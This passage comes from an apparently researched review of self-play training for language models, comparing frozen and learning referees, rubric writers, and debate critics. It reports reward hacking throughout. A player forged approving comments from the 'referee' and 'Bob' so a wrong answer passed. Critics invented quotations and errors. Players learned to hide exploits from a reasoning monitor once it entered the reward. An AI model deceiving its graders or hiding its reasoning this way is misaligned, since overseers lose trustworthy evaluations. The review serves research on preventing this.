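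Training doesn't stop at that point. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, so four essays scoring 9.1, 9.0, 9.0 and 8.9 get the same advantages as four scoring 8, 6, 6 and 4. If the small differences come from the wording of the opening line, the player now trains at full strength on opening lines, so a referee that the players have outgrown is also easy to exploit.

In Language Self-Play (September 2025), Kuba and colleagues kept the reward model frozen. They acknowledge that when answers can't be verified, the reward model's judgement limits how good the player can become. That limit depends heavily on the choice of reward model. With an OpenAssistant model, every training method they used raised the reward but not the AlpacaEval results. A Skywork-Reward-V2 model was much more reliable.

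With the Skywork model, Kuba and colleagues used self-play to further train a player that had already been trained conventionally, on human-supplied prompts. Its win rate against the original model rose from 40.9% to 43.1%, but fell to 40.0% when they left out the added rubric score. The gains were uneven, with the win rate rising from 28.7% to 46.3% on Vicuna, a set of conversational questions, but falling on Koala, a set of typical chatbot queries. The researchers suspect the Challenger's instructions had become too uniformly neat and structured.

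### Training on the model's own verdicts

The simplest way to let a referee learn is to make the player its own referee. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan and colleagues, 2024) did this with a fixed grading prompt. The model grades several of its own answers to a prompt, then trains to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest-scoring one. Each update changes the referee too, because both roles share the same weights. But nothing in the loop checks whether the model's verdicts were right, and Chu and colleagues warn that this can reinforce the referee's biases. Zhou's main experiment, in which acceptance rose but accuracy did not, had a similar setup.

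In *Multi-Agent Evolve*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave one model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, three roles. A Proposer writes questions, a Solver answers them, and a Judge scores both from 1 to 10. The rewards from all three roles update the same weights. However, the Judge's reward depends only on the format of its output. It earns 1 for giving exactly one score in the required tags, 0.5 for giving several and 0 for giving none, so a Judge that gave every answer a 9 in the right format would earn the full reward.

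The method still worked on tasks with known answers. The average over 22 benchmarks rose from 55.3 to 59.9 when the Proposer could draw on 967 existing questions without their answers, and to 58.5 when it started from 16 questions that the model had written. Without the Judge's own training, the 59.9 average fell to 57.2. This drop mainly shows the value of training the model to write scores that the code can read. It doesn't compare a learning referee with a frozen one, because training the Proposer and Solver still updated the Judge's weights.

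None of the 22 benchmarks tests persuasive or creative writing. Chen and colleagues note that unsuitable prompts could lead the Proposer to produce only open-ended writing questions, and that the model then did worse on most benchmarks.

URPO, which trains one model as both player and referee in a single step, bears more directly on whether a model can teach itself to judge. According to the review by Wang and colleagues, URPO often failed to produce a reliable referee when the model generated all its own rewards, and the model also needed human preference data. J-Zero relies on such data too, despite its name, because its referee starts as a Skywork reward model already trained on preference data.

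### J-Zero: labels based on how an answer was made

In J-Zero (August 2026), Chu and colleagues train the referee on pairs of answers without asking it which answer is better. The label comes from how the code produced each answer. Each round has four stages:

1. The Challenger writes tasks, the Solver answers each one several times, and the referee scores every answer from 0 to 1. The Challenger earns 1 minus the average score, with penalties for repetitive or malformed tasks. It trains for 5 steps.
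2. The Challenger, now frozen, writes a larger pool of tasks. The code keeps those on which the Solver's scores vary most.
3. The Solver trains on these tasks for 15 steps, with the referee's score as its reward.
4. The code builds pairs of answers to tasks held out from the Solver's training, and the referee trains on them for 8 steps.

The referee stays frozen during the first three stages. Half of its training pairs are of each kind:

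- **Solver over Challenger.** Both models answer the same task. The code labels the Solver's answer as better, because the Solver has trained to answer tasks and the Challenger only to write them.
- **Decomposed over one-shot.** The Challenger splits a task into three to five subtasks, the Solver answers each, and the Challenger combines the results. The code labels the combined answer as better than one the Solver wrote in a single attempt. For a family holiday in Paris, the subtasks included travel from New York, hotels, activities for the children and restaurants.

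The referee's loss on each pair is:

loss = −log σ(score of the preferred answer − score of the other answer)

Here σ converts a difference in score into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry model. The loss is 0.31 if the referee scores the preferred answer one point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores it one point lower. Training therefore corrects the referee most strongly when its ranking contradicts the label, even if the label is wrong and the ranking is right.

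Chu and colleagues checked the labels by having Claude Opus 4.8 compare the two answers in each pair, in both orders. Leaving out ties, it agreed with these shares of the labels:

| Kind of pair | Round 1 | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Solver over Challenger | 87.9% | falling to about 66% |
| Decomposed over one-shot | 21.1% | above 50% from round 4, then about 70–80% |

In round 1, the decomposed answer was usually worse. Chu and colleagues explain that splitting up a task helps only once the Solver can handle the parts. They argue that the two kinds of pair complement each other, since one is reliable early and the other late. But the referee trained on equal numbers of both from the start, so only about 55% of its round 1 labels were right by this measure. Most of the wrong labels marked combined answers as better, so the errors weren't random. It would be safer to leave out the decomposed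 pairs until a spot check shows that most of their labels are right.

### How much the updates added

J-Zero beats R-Zero, the stronger of two earlier self-play methods, by 4.2 points on verifiable tasks and 8.0 on open-ended ones, averaged over players with 4 and 8 billion parameters. R-Zero rewards agreement among a model's answers, which doesn't work for open-ended tasks, so these headline gains include the benefit of having a suitable referee at all.

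Comparing J-Zero with a frozen-referee version isolates the effect of the updates. These are the results for Qwen3-4B-Base:

| Referee | Verifiable average | Open-ended average |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 44.91 | 9.58 |
| 8 billion parameters, frozen | 52.72 | 16.37 |
| 8 billion parameters, learning | 54.38 | 20.81 |
| 3 billion parameters, frozen | 52.06 | 19.58 |
| 3 billion parameters, learning | 52.62 | 22.33 |

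Updating the larger referee instead of freezing it added 1.7 points on verifiable tasks and 4.4 on open-ended ones. The frozen version achieved about four-fifths of the updated version's gain on verifiable tasks and three-fifths on open-ended ones. The choice of referee model also mattered on open-ended tasks, where the smaller frozen referee beat the larger frozen one by 3.2 points and came within 1.2 points of the larger one that learned.

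The frozen and learning versions improved together for about three rounds, or 45 Solver steps. The frozen version then levelled off, while the learning one kept improving through round 10. R-Zero and G-Zero both peaked after two rounds.

Chu and colleagues conclude that the Solver had reached the frozen referee's ceiling. That is plausible, but exploitation of the referee could also cause a plateau by cancelling out real gains. If the players have reached the ceiling, the referee's scores for different answers to the same task should bunch together. If they are exploiting the referee, its scores should keep rising while independent ratings stay flat or fall.

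Some evidence suggests that the learning referee didn't simply absorb the Solver's habits. Chu and colleagues tested it after every round on RM-Bench, a separate set of answer pairs. Its average accuracy rose from 92.6% to 94.0%. On the hardest pairs, where the better answer has the plainer style, it rose from 85.1% to 89.9%, so polish misled the referee less often. The referee might still have misjudged the Solver's latest answers, which RM-Bench doesn't contain.

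The gains in writing are also less certain than they look from the averages. Other models scored all the open-ended tests, and Chu and colleagues used the reported benchmarks to decide when to stop each method's training. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the player, J-Zero raised the open-ended average by only 0.35 points over the untrained model.

### EvoLM: a frozen grader with a learning rubric writer

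A referee that works from a rubric chooses criteria and applies them. *EvoLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) trains only the part of the referee that chooses them. Qwen3-8B both answers prompts and writes a rubric for each one. A much smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, scores the answers against the rubric and stays frozen, like the referee in *SCOPE*. Training alternates between 50 steps on answering prompts and 50 on writing rubrics.

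The rubric writer trains on pairs of answers to the same question, one from the current player and one from a version 20 to 100 steps older. The code assumes that the later answer is better. The rubric's reward is:

reward = 0.7 × (later answer's score − earlier answer's score) + 0.3 × (1 if the format is valid, otherwise 0)

A valid rubric earns 0.58 if the grader gives the later answer 0.9 and the earlier one 0.5, but 0.30 if the grader gives both answers 0.7. The rubric writer therefore learns to find criteria on which the small grader will favour later answers.

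Training makes these criteria more concrete. For a question about the largest area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 48, the untrained model wrote five general criteria with equal weights, such as whether the answer used a suitable method. The trained rubric writer gave 80% of the weight to whether the answer was 144. A small grader can check this easily, but the check is reliable only if the rubric writer solved the problem correctly. The rubric writer and the player are the same model, so they may make the same mistake, and the player would then earn a reward for it.

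For writing, the easiest criteria to check may not be the most important. Another prompt is for an opinion article from the perspective of an Austrian Muslim woman, with three titled sections and set numbers of placeholders for anecdotes, quotes and scenarios. At step 100, her perspective had 30% of the rubric's weight, and coherence and flow had 20%. By step 1,000, the sections and placeholders had 60%, and coherence was no longer included. Dropping coherence can raise the rubric writer's reward if the small grader can't judge it consistently, but readers would still notice if the article were incoherent.

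### What EvoLM's results show about freezing

Li and colleagues trained the same kind of player against several referees. RewardBench 2 tests how often a referee picks the best of several answers, usually four. The player's average covers twelve benchmarks, of which AlpacaEval is the only general test of open-ended writing:

| Source of reward | Referee on RewardBench 2 | Player's average | Player on AlpacaEval |
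|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork reward model, frozen | 86.4% | 59.7% | 28.3% |
| Rubrics from GPT-4.1 | 36.6% | 66.7% | 45.5% |
| Rubrics from Qwen3-8B, not trained to write them | 26.2% | 67.5% | 45.9% |
| Rubric writer trained first, then frozen | 46.0% | 68.3% | 35.1% |
| EvoLM, rubric writer keeps learning | 46.0% | 69.3% | 42.2% |

In EvoLM, the referee with by far the best test score produced the worst player, which Li and colleagues attribute to over-optimisation. In J-Zero, a frozen reward model from the same Skywork series produced clear gains. But J-Zero used a KL penalty ten times as strong and trained the Solver for at most 150 steps, compared with 500 in EvoLM. The players and tasks also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that a frozen referee can be safe in a short run but fail in a longer one.

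The result is weaker evidence against freezing in general. The rubric writers in the second, third and fourth rows were also frozen, and their players did nearly as well as EvoLM's. EvoLM's 1.8-point lead over the untrained rubric writer comes entirely from two coding benchmarks. On the other ten, EvoLM averages 67.7% and the untrained rubric writer averages 67.8%. On AlpacaEval, the untrained rubric writer's player did better by 3.7 points.

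Results with other models are similar. With OLMo-3-7B, letting the rubric writer learn raised the player's average only from 63.9% to 64.0%. A Llama-3.1-8B player reached 43.8% with a Llama rubric writer that kept learning, but 46.9% with a stronger Qwen3-8B writer that Li and colleagues had trained earlier and then frozen.

Small differences in these averages may be weak evidence about the rubrics. When Li and colleagues used a simpler reward with no format check, only 23% of rubrics had a valid format by the end, yet the player's average was 69.5%.

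A more direct test compared EvoLM's rubrics with expert-written ones on health and research questions that were not in the training data. Rankings based on EvoLM's rubrics matched the expert-based rankings on 58.4% of health pairs and 59.3% of research pairs, compared with 53.0% and 57.2% for the untrained rubric writer. Training brought the rubrics somewhat closer to expert judgement, although guessing would score about 50%.

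### When the later answer is worse

Li and colleagues assume that later answers are better, but they report no outside check of this. The assumption is reasonable while the player is improving. If the player has begun to exploit the referee, later answers contain more of the exploit, and the referee learns from the labels to approve it.

Suppose a player has started to put invented statistics in its essays. They appear in 10% of the earlier essays and 60% of the later ones, and the essays are otherwise equally good. The code pairs earlier and later essays at random and labels every later essay as better:

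| Where the invented statistic appears | Pairs out of 100 | What the label rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the later essay | 54 | Including it |
| Only in the earlier essay | 4 | Leaving it out |
| In both or neither | 42 | Neither choice |

Among the 58 pairs where the statistic could make a difference, the label favours the essay with the statistic in 54, or 93%. A referee trained to convergence with J-Zero's loss would learn to add log(54/4), or about 2.6 points, for an invented statistic. If it added 0.5 points before training, an essay with the statistic would go from beating an equally good one without it 62% of the time to beating it 93% of the time. A few training steps would move the referee only part of the way, but every update would increase the bonus.

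The player then has more reason to invent statistics, and soon every essay contains one. Earlier and later essays no longer differ in whether they include an invented statistic, so training on new pairs doesn't remove the bonus. Accuracy on the training pairs doesn't reveal the problem, because the referee's judgments match the labels.

The same thing can happen when the essays really are improving. If later essays have better arguments and more invented statistics, most labels are right, but the referee still learns to reward both. A spot check should therefore include both randomly chosen pairs and pairs in which only one essay uses a suspected trick.

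J-Zero's Solver-over-Challenger pairs have the same weakness, because only the Solver trains to raise the referee's score for answers. A trick it learns will appear more often in its answers, which are labelled as preferred, than in the Challenger's. Decomposed pairs may be safer because the Challenger writes the final version of the preferred answer and may leave out a trick that appears in the Solver's one-shot answer. But these combined answers may be longer, and the referee could learn to reward length.

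GAD's discriminator avoided this problem because it always had genuine reference answers. Mixing even a few hundred good human essays into the referee's training pairs could help in the same way, though the referee might overfit to them or reward human quirks.

### When to freeze and when to update

A frozen referee is the better starting point. In J-Zero, it did as well as a learning one for about three rounds, and in EvoLM, frozen rubric writers were competitive throughout. A frozen referee also makes problems easier to diagnose, because any change in the scores must come from the players or the tasks. Two or three frozen referees are worth trying before building a system to update one, since switching between frozen referees changed J-Zero's open-ended results almost as much as updating did.

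The referee should be updated when its J on the players' newest essays starts to fall and there is a trustworthy source of labels. The blind comparison suggested for G-Zero's hints can also test these labels. If people agree with 60 labels out of 100, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so the labels are probably better than chance but still poor. If they agree with about half, the referee should stay frozen.

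If J has collapsed, the newest essays are a bad source of labels because they are full of whatever the referee wrongly rewarded. It is safer to return to an earlier checkpoint of the players and update the referee from there, adding some of the later essays as examples that readers have marked as bad.

It also helps if the part of the referee that gets updated is one people can inspect, such as a rubric. Anyone reading EvoLM's rubrics could see that coherence had disappeared from them, whereas a similar change in a reward model's parameters would be invisible. A simple safeguard is to fix a few criteria, such as coherence and factual accuracy, set a minimum weight for each, and let the rubric writer choose the rest.

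**How often to update.** EvoLM's player scored best, averaging 69.3%, when training switched roles every 50 steps. It averaged 67.9% with switches every 2 steps and 68.7% with switches every 100, so the exact interval seems to matter little. J-Zero updated its referee after every 15 Solver steps, at half the Solver's learning rate. An interval of 15 to 50 player steps is therefore a reasonable first choice, with a spot check of the labels before each update. More frequent updates are not automatically safer, since Wolf and colleagues, as described by Wang and colleagues, found that repeatedly refreshing a reward model reduced over-optimisation only with certain update methods and choices of which data to carry over.

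The same version of the referee should score every essay in a GRPO group. Otherwise, one essay may beat another only because the version that scored it gives higher scores. Scores from before and after an update aren't comparable either, so each new version should also score a fixed set of old essays to show how far the scale has moved.

**What to keep fixed.** Even when the referee learns, some things should stay the same:

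- A hidden anchor, in this case a set of essays that people have rated. Adding newly rated essays at each check keeps it relevant to the players' current work.
- A frozen copy of the original referee. If it and the current version start to disagree about new essays, people should read those essays to find out which is right.
- Every earlier version of the referee and players, so that a bad update can be reversed.
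- The instructions given to the human raters, since changing them would change the standard itself.

These fixed points can also be used to test for referee drift, but none of them should become part of the reward. Wang and colleagues describe coding experiments in which a monitor that read the players' reasoning detected reward hacking well. When the experimenters added the monitor to the training signal, players learned to keep exploiting the task without revealing it in their reasoning.

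## Adding an opponent who argues against the answer

Besides freezing or updating the referee, researchers can train a critic to argue to the referee that an answer is wrong. The critic improves along with the player, so it may keep pointing out flaws that a weaker referee would miss. Elasky and colleagues found that an untrained critic helps only if it judges answers better than the referee does and the referee checks its claims. Training the critic adds a risk because the critic, like the player, is rewarded for persuading the referee.

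### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a form of self-play:

1. Two players see a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements.
3. A judge reads the exchange and picks the player who said the most useful true things.
4. One player's gain is the other's loss, and training makes each better at winning.

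The judge would be a person or a model trained to predict a person's verdicts. After training, users need only the opening answer.

Their example question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that the express service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow the line of argument that the players think will decide the matter, rather than compare every advantage of both places.

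The method depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues say has to be tested for each kind of task. If lying is harder, honesty is the best strategy, and training should lead to it.

"AI Safety via Debate" uses an analogy from complexity theory to argue for adding an opponent. A judge with limited time can check any answer that comes with a short proof (the class NP). If two perfect debaters argue before the same judge, their debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, which covers everything a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a billion. She then gives a count for each half of the range, Bob names a half where the count is wrong, and they repeat this within that half. After about 30 rounds only one number is left and the judge can check whether it is prime,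 though few essays can be divided into parts this easy to check.

The paper's only experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that saw six pixels of each image. When the pixels were chosen at random, it identified the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of the time, even when the liar defended whichever wrong digit was easiest to defend.

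### Training a critic at Google DeepMind

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested debate training on a much more capable model. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, means training on a model referee's scores. Kenton also led the 2024 tests of debate without training.

The player was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the frozen referee was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The tasks were competition mathematics problems, and the researchers used the answer key only for measurement. On its own, the referee solved 66.7% of the held-out problems. The player started slightly below that and soon overtook it.

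One set of weights played both Alice, who solves the problem, and Bob, who criticises the solution. Both reason privately before writing anything that the other player or the referee can see. The experiment compared four set-ups:

| Set-up | What determines Alice's reward |
|---|---|
| A | The referee reads Alice's solution |
| AB | The referee reads the solution and Bob's critique |
| ABA | The referee also reads Alice's reply to the critique |
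| True answers | A program compares Alice's final answer with the key |

For each verdict, the referee votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. If six votes go to Alice, she earns 0.75 and Bob earns 0.25. Averaging the votes gives a finer signal than a single yes or no. Each run limited Bob's critique to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalized him more the further he exceeded the limit.

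To train both roles, the code picks one turn at random, keeps everything before it the same, and samples several versions of that turn. Bob's critiques therefore compete with other critiques of the same solution, and Alice's solutions with other solutions to the same problem.

### The Matthews correlation coefficient

Kenton and colleagues tracked the referee with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is the correlation between its verdicts and the truth. It is 1 for a perfect referee, 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information, and −1 for one that is always wrong:

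MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP is the number of right answers the referee accepts, and FN is the number it rejects. FP is the number of wrong answers it accepts, and TN is the number it rejects.

The hypothetical referee in the first section accepted 36 of 40 good answers and 18 of 60 bad ones. Its MCC is (36 × 42 − 18 × 4) / √(54 × 40 × 60 × 46), or about 0.59. Once players have learned to get 48 of the 60 bad answers accepted, the MCC falls to 0.13 and J falls from 0.6 to 0.1.

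The two measures are closely related. If a is the share of answers that are right and q is the share that the referee accepts, then:

MCC = J × √[a(1 − a)] / √[q(1 − q)]

MCC can therefore change with the player's accuracy, even if the referee's error rates stay the same. The effect is small here. With a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 30%, MCC is 0.62 when 66% of answers are right and 0.60 when 75% are. A large fall in MCC over that range means the referee has become worse at judging the player's answers.

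### What the critic changed

Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while MCC fell steadily, and accuracy peaked early and then declined. With Bob, MCC took much longer to fall, and accuracy stayed near its peak.

| Set-up | Runs | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.7263 |
| AB | 4 | 0.7474 |
| True answers | 1 | 0.7730 |

Kenton and colleagues report that debate recovered 45% of the gap between training on the referee alone and training on true answers:

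(0.7474 − 0.7263) / (0.7730 − 0.7263) = 0.0211 / 0.0467 ≈ 0.45

The percentage is less certain than the two-point gain it is based on, because the top of the gap comes from a single run. If that run had peaked one point higher, debate would have recovered 37% of the gap, and if it had peaked one point lower, 57%. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

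The steadiness matters more than the height of the peak because finding the peak requires an answer key, which someone training a model on essays doesn't have. Without a critic, that person would probably train past the peak and see only a rising score.

Debate took longer to reach its best accuracy. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles stable, and used only half of each batch to train Alice's solutions.

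The critic prevented a behavior seen in the transcripts of set-up A, where Alice learned to add comments in the voice of the referee or of Bob, who wasn't taking part. About 90% of solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. In one problem, Alice had to count the orders in which a secretary might type the letters left after lunch. She assumed that the ninth letter always arrives next and is typed first, and answered 128. The correct count is 704, because the secretary may have typed that letter already or may receive it later. Alice then added comments in which "Bob" found no flaws and "Judge" called the logic clean, and the real referee accepted the solution. Over the run, the referee's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

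With a real Bob, these habits didn't develop, though Alice still took shortcuts. Some of Bob's critiques caught real errors. In one problem, Alice placed the minimum of an expression at a value the variables could never reach. Bob pointed this out in a few sentences, and the referee checked the point and rejected the answer. Other critiques were quibbles, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers, and these seldom won a majority of the votes.

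### A weaker referee and players told to mislead

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the referee by turning off its reasoning and limiting its responses to under 50 words, so that it could hardly solve a problem itself. The number of debate turns now made a clear difference, with ABA keeping MCC and accuracy highest, followed by AB and then A. With Alice's reply included, accuracy under the weakened referee was nearly the same as under the normal referee with AB. The extra turn did not help the normal referee.

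The arguments got worse. When the weakened referee was judging, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution and claimed that Alice had misread the problem, and Alice began replying with accusations and capital letters. Alice's opening solutions still improved, and users would see only those.

In another test, the prompt told Alice to give a convincing wrong answer. At first Alice did so, sometimes clumsily, as in one solution that included the remark "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Training overrode the prompt, and accuracy recovered to about the same peak as in the ordinary runs, with debate again ahead of set-up A. Solving the problem was evidently an easier way to win than hiding a mistake. When the prompts told both players to mislead the weakened referee, Alice's accuracy still recovered, but Bob kept inventing errors, which the referee still accepted.

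Instructing Bob to be honest was just as ineffective. His usual prompt said to confirm correct solutions, but his reward rose whenever the referee rejected one. Bob often conceded early in training but hardly ever did by the end. A prompt that told him to attack produced the same behaviour. A designer who wants an honest critic therefore has to reward honesty, because the effect of asking for it in the prompt won't last.

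### Remedies that failed

Kenton and colleagues also tried several simpler changes:

- **Comparing pairs.** The referee saw two of Alice's solutions and chose the better, which earned 1 while the other earned 0. The hope was that a correct solution would expose a wrong one. The player exploited this referee faster than one that read solutions singly.
- **Numbered steps.** Alice had to write short numbered steps that the referee could check one at a time. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster.
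- **Draws, or a frozen critic.** Preliminary runs that allowed draws, or that used a separate critic that didn't train, did about as well as set-up A or worse.

The failure of pairwise comparison matters for writing, where comparison is often the natural choice. When both answers are wrong, the referee must still reward one, so its choice depends on something other than correctness. Likewise, when two essays share a serious fault, it must reward one despite the fault. The test was preliminary, but it gives no reason to expect comparison alone to protect a referee.

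When trained on only a fifth of the problems, the player learned to exploit the referee sooner. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a trick that fools the referee on one problem tends to work on others, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to the problem. A few hundred essay prompts could therefore be enough to teach a player tricks that work on any prompt.

### When the critic exploits the referee

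The good results depended on the word limit. In preliminary runs without one, Bob's critiques grew much longer, the referee favoured the longer text, and Bob won almost every debate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add in a blog post, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that Alice's accuracy collapsed in these runs. The paper warns that debate training will probably lead the players to exploit the referee unless the designer restricts them.

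A 150-word limit was still enough to prevent this, although Bob became more aggressive and sometimes dominated. The limit's drawback is that some real flaws take more than 150 words to explain.

A further experiment suggests why bluffing is attractive. Kenton and colleagues froze Alice and trained only Bob, this time using the answer key. Bob learned to judge solutions well when he was rewarded for saying correctly whether they were right, but he improved only slowly when he was rewarded for bringing the referee to the right verdict. So he could recognise a wrong answer but had trouble convincing this referee of the truth. The referee may have been too inconsistent to learn from, or its first opinion too hard to change.

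Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent experiment in which the critic did exploit the referee. The players were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which could already solve most of the problems, so the researchers limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. The referee was the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh language, and the referee rejected more and more correct answers. The player's accuracy still kept rising and ended higher than that of a player trained without a critic. The experiment ran each set-up only once.

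The two trends are compatible. Suppose that 70% of answers are right, and that a referee swayed by the opponent accepts 10% of the right ones and 2% of the wrong ones. J is then only 0.08, but it is positive, so right answers still become more common. However, the referee accepts only 7.6% of answers overall, so it accepts none in about 53% of groups of eight. If the reward is a plain yes or no, those groups give GRPO no training signal.

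Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept some of this. They compare Bob to a defence attorney, who argues the case whether or not the client is guilty, and they care mainly about the solutions Alice learns to write. This is reasonable as long as J stays above zero. But reusing such a critic to check finished work would be a mistake, because its objections would no longer indicate that anything was wrong.

### The advantage of speaking last

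In AB, Alice has to write a solution that will survive any objection, while Bob can read the solution before choosing the objection most likely to work. The referee reads Bob's objection last, and Alice cannot reply. In a four-turn version in the concurrent experiment, Alice could reply, but the critic then spoke again. The critic learned to call the solution correct in its first statement and attack it in its final one, when Alice could no longer answer.

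The digit game in Irving and colleagues' paper shows how large the advantage can be, and one way to shrink it. These are the honest player's win rates with six pixels:

| | Honest player moves first | Honest player moves second |
|---|---|---|
| Liar can change the claimed digit during play | 67.4% | 81.5% |
| Liar must name a digit before play starts | 87.4% | 90.4% |

Moving second gave a 14-point advantage when the liar could adapt, but only a 3-point advantage when the liar had to commit to a claim. An equivalent rule for a critic would require it to state its verdict and main objection in its first turn, and the referee would ignore any new ones. Elasky and colleagues applied part of this rule by not letting debaters switch sides during a debate.

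Researchers have proposed other repairs:

- **Simultaneous statements.** Both sides write their final statements without seeing each other's. Neither has the last word, but neither can answer the other's final point.
- **Two debates in opposite orders.** The referee reads both and decides who did better overall. This suits two players with rival essays better than a player and a critic, whose roles can't be swapped.
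- **A handicap.** In Go, the player who moves second gets extra points. A fixed bonus added to all of Alice's rewards would do nothing under GRPO, which subtracts the group's average. The handicap has to change the verdicts, for example by requiring six votes out of eight to reject an answer.
- **A penalty for false objections.** The critic loses reward if Alice can show that its objection is baseless. The referee has to decide whether Alice has shown this, so its weaknesses still matter.

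No published work has yet tested any of these in training language-model debaters against a referee that Bob had learned to exploit. Irving and colleagues suggest asking the judge for its opinion after every statement, a check that needs no answer key. If the final statement keeps reversing the verdict, whichever side makes it, the speaking order is deciding the debates.

### Whether the critic has to train

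Training two roles is slow and expensive, so it would help to know whether a critic that is only prompted is good enough. Researchers at Arcadia Alignment (2026) studied this by selecting among sampled outputs, without changing any weights. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, scored every solution-critique pair. The researchers could then calculate what would happen if the player, the critic or both submitted their best of several attempts.

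Here is an invented example with two programs and three critiques of each:

| | Referee's score after each critique | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program X | 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.1 |
| Program Y | 0.6, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.5 |

X wins with an ordinary critic because its average score is higher, but Y wins if the critic always submits its most damaging attempt. Choosing Y is an improvement if the bug described in the critique that scored 0.1 is real, and a mistake if the bug was invented.

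Without a critic, picking the solutions the referee rated highest raised the referee's score but lowered accuracy on programming problems. Adding an ordinary critic removed this effect, and choosing the most damaging of ten critiques added almost nothing. Letting the player reply raised accuracy on programming and on ARC-AGI visual puzzles, but lowered it on formal proofs. The main tests used only 28 questions, at about $500 each for the debaters' text, so they could have missed a small benefit from stronger critics.

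A follow-up analysis found that extra critiques helped mostly when the researchers averaged the referee's scores across them. With a fixed budget, collecting several independent critiques and averaging the scores is therefore a sensible first choice.

One published transcript shows that the most damaging critique isn't always the soundest. A program used a wrong formula for the expected length of a random walk. In the critique that reduced the program's score to zero, the critic gave a small test case where the formula yields 6 and claimed that the correct value was 4, but it is 5. The test case still showed that the formula was wrong, so the verdict was right, but the referee apparently didn't notice the critic's error.

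These results seem to conflict with Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, where a critic that didn't train was no help. The most likely explanation is a difference in how strongly the player is optimized against the critic. A long training run can teach a player to write solutions that a fixed critic fails to fault, which choosing the best of 10 or 20 solutions can't do. For selection or a short run, a prompted critic is worth trying first, and a trained one if that fails.

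### Earlier debate training

Before these experiments, Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to debate questions about short stories in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). As in Khan and colleagues' tests, the referee could not see the story, and each debater had to defend an assigned answer. The referee was a version of GPT-4 Turbo fine-tuned on human verdicts. Training used a form of DPO that accounted for the referee's confidence.

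As the debaters learned to win, the referee's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Models trained to persuade the same referee without an opponent also became more convincing, but the referee became no more accurate. The debaters came to quote almost twice as much of the story, while the unopposed models quoted less and repeated themselves. The debaters' learned strategies also worked much more consistently on a different referee, GPT-4o, than the unopposed models' strategies did.

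Answering the opponent seems to have contributed little. When Arnesen and colleagues showed the referee two unopposed speeches side by side, it was right 75% of the time, compared with 77% after full debates. Most of the benefit came from having evidence for both sides. For an essay referee, asking for the best case on each side may therefore achieve much of what a full debate would. However, the experiment measured only the referee's accuracy, and the debaters could not learn to give better answers because their sides were assigned.

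### Where prover–estimator debate broke down

In a long debate, a dishonest player can split a false claim into so many difficult parts that nobody can find the faulty one. In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover–estimator debate to prevent this. A prover breaks a claim into subclaims, and an estimator gives each one a probability of being true. The prover picks the subclaim whose probability it judges least accurate and breaks that subclaim down further. At the end, a trusted checker rules on a claim simple enough to verify. In theory, the prover gains nothing by hiding a flaw if the estimator's probabilities are accurate.

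Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, a paper for an AAAI symposium, trained language models to play this game on reading-comprehension questions. The estimator learned from its Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the truth (1 or 0), and the prover learned through GRPO. Each of the theory's main assumptions failed:

| Assumption | What happened in training |
|---|---|
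| The estimator's probabilities are accurate | Its Brier score fluctuated without steady improvement |
| Subclaims bear on the claim they came from | They drifted to other matters |
| The prover learns to exploit the estimator's errors | It barely changed from the starting model, and its reward stayed near or below zero |
| The final check is reliable | Rewards were noisy and only weakly related to correctness |

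In a published transcript, the estimator's probabilities stayed close to 0.5, which gives a Brier score of about 0.25 whether the claim is true or false. These failures reinforced one another because irrelevant subclaims are hard to check, unreliable checks give the estimator little to learn from, and an estimator that always stays near 0.5 gives the prover no clear error to exploit.

Guan and Hou conclude that the game's incentives don't translate into something that gradient-based training can learn, but their evidence is too limited to establish this. The main model had only 1 billion parameters, and the prover was updated at most 20 times, once every five iterations in a run of up to 100. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better, but those runs were also short. The experiment still shows that a guarantee about perfect players does little to predict the outcome of a particular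 training run. Guan and Hou advise testing the parts first, by confirming that the checker's judgments are consistent and that a prompted model can write relevant subclaims.

### What tasks without right answers would require

Kenton and colleagues say the most important open question is whether the benefit extends beyond tasks with verifiable answers. For it to extend to essays, at least four things would have to be true.

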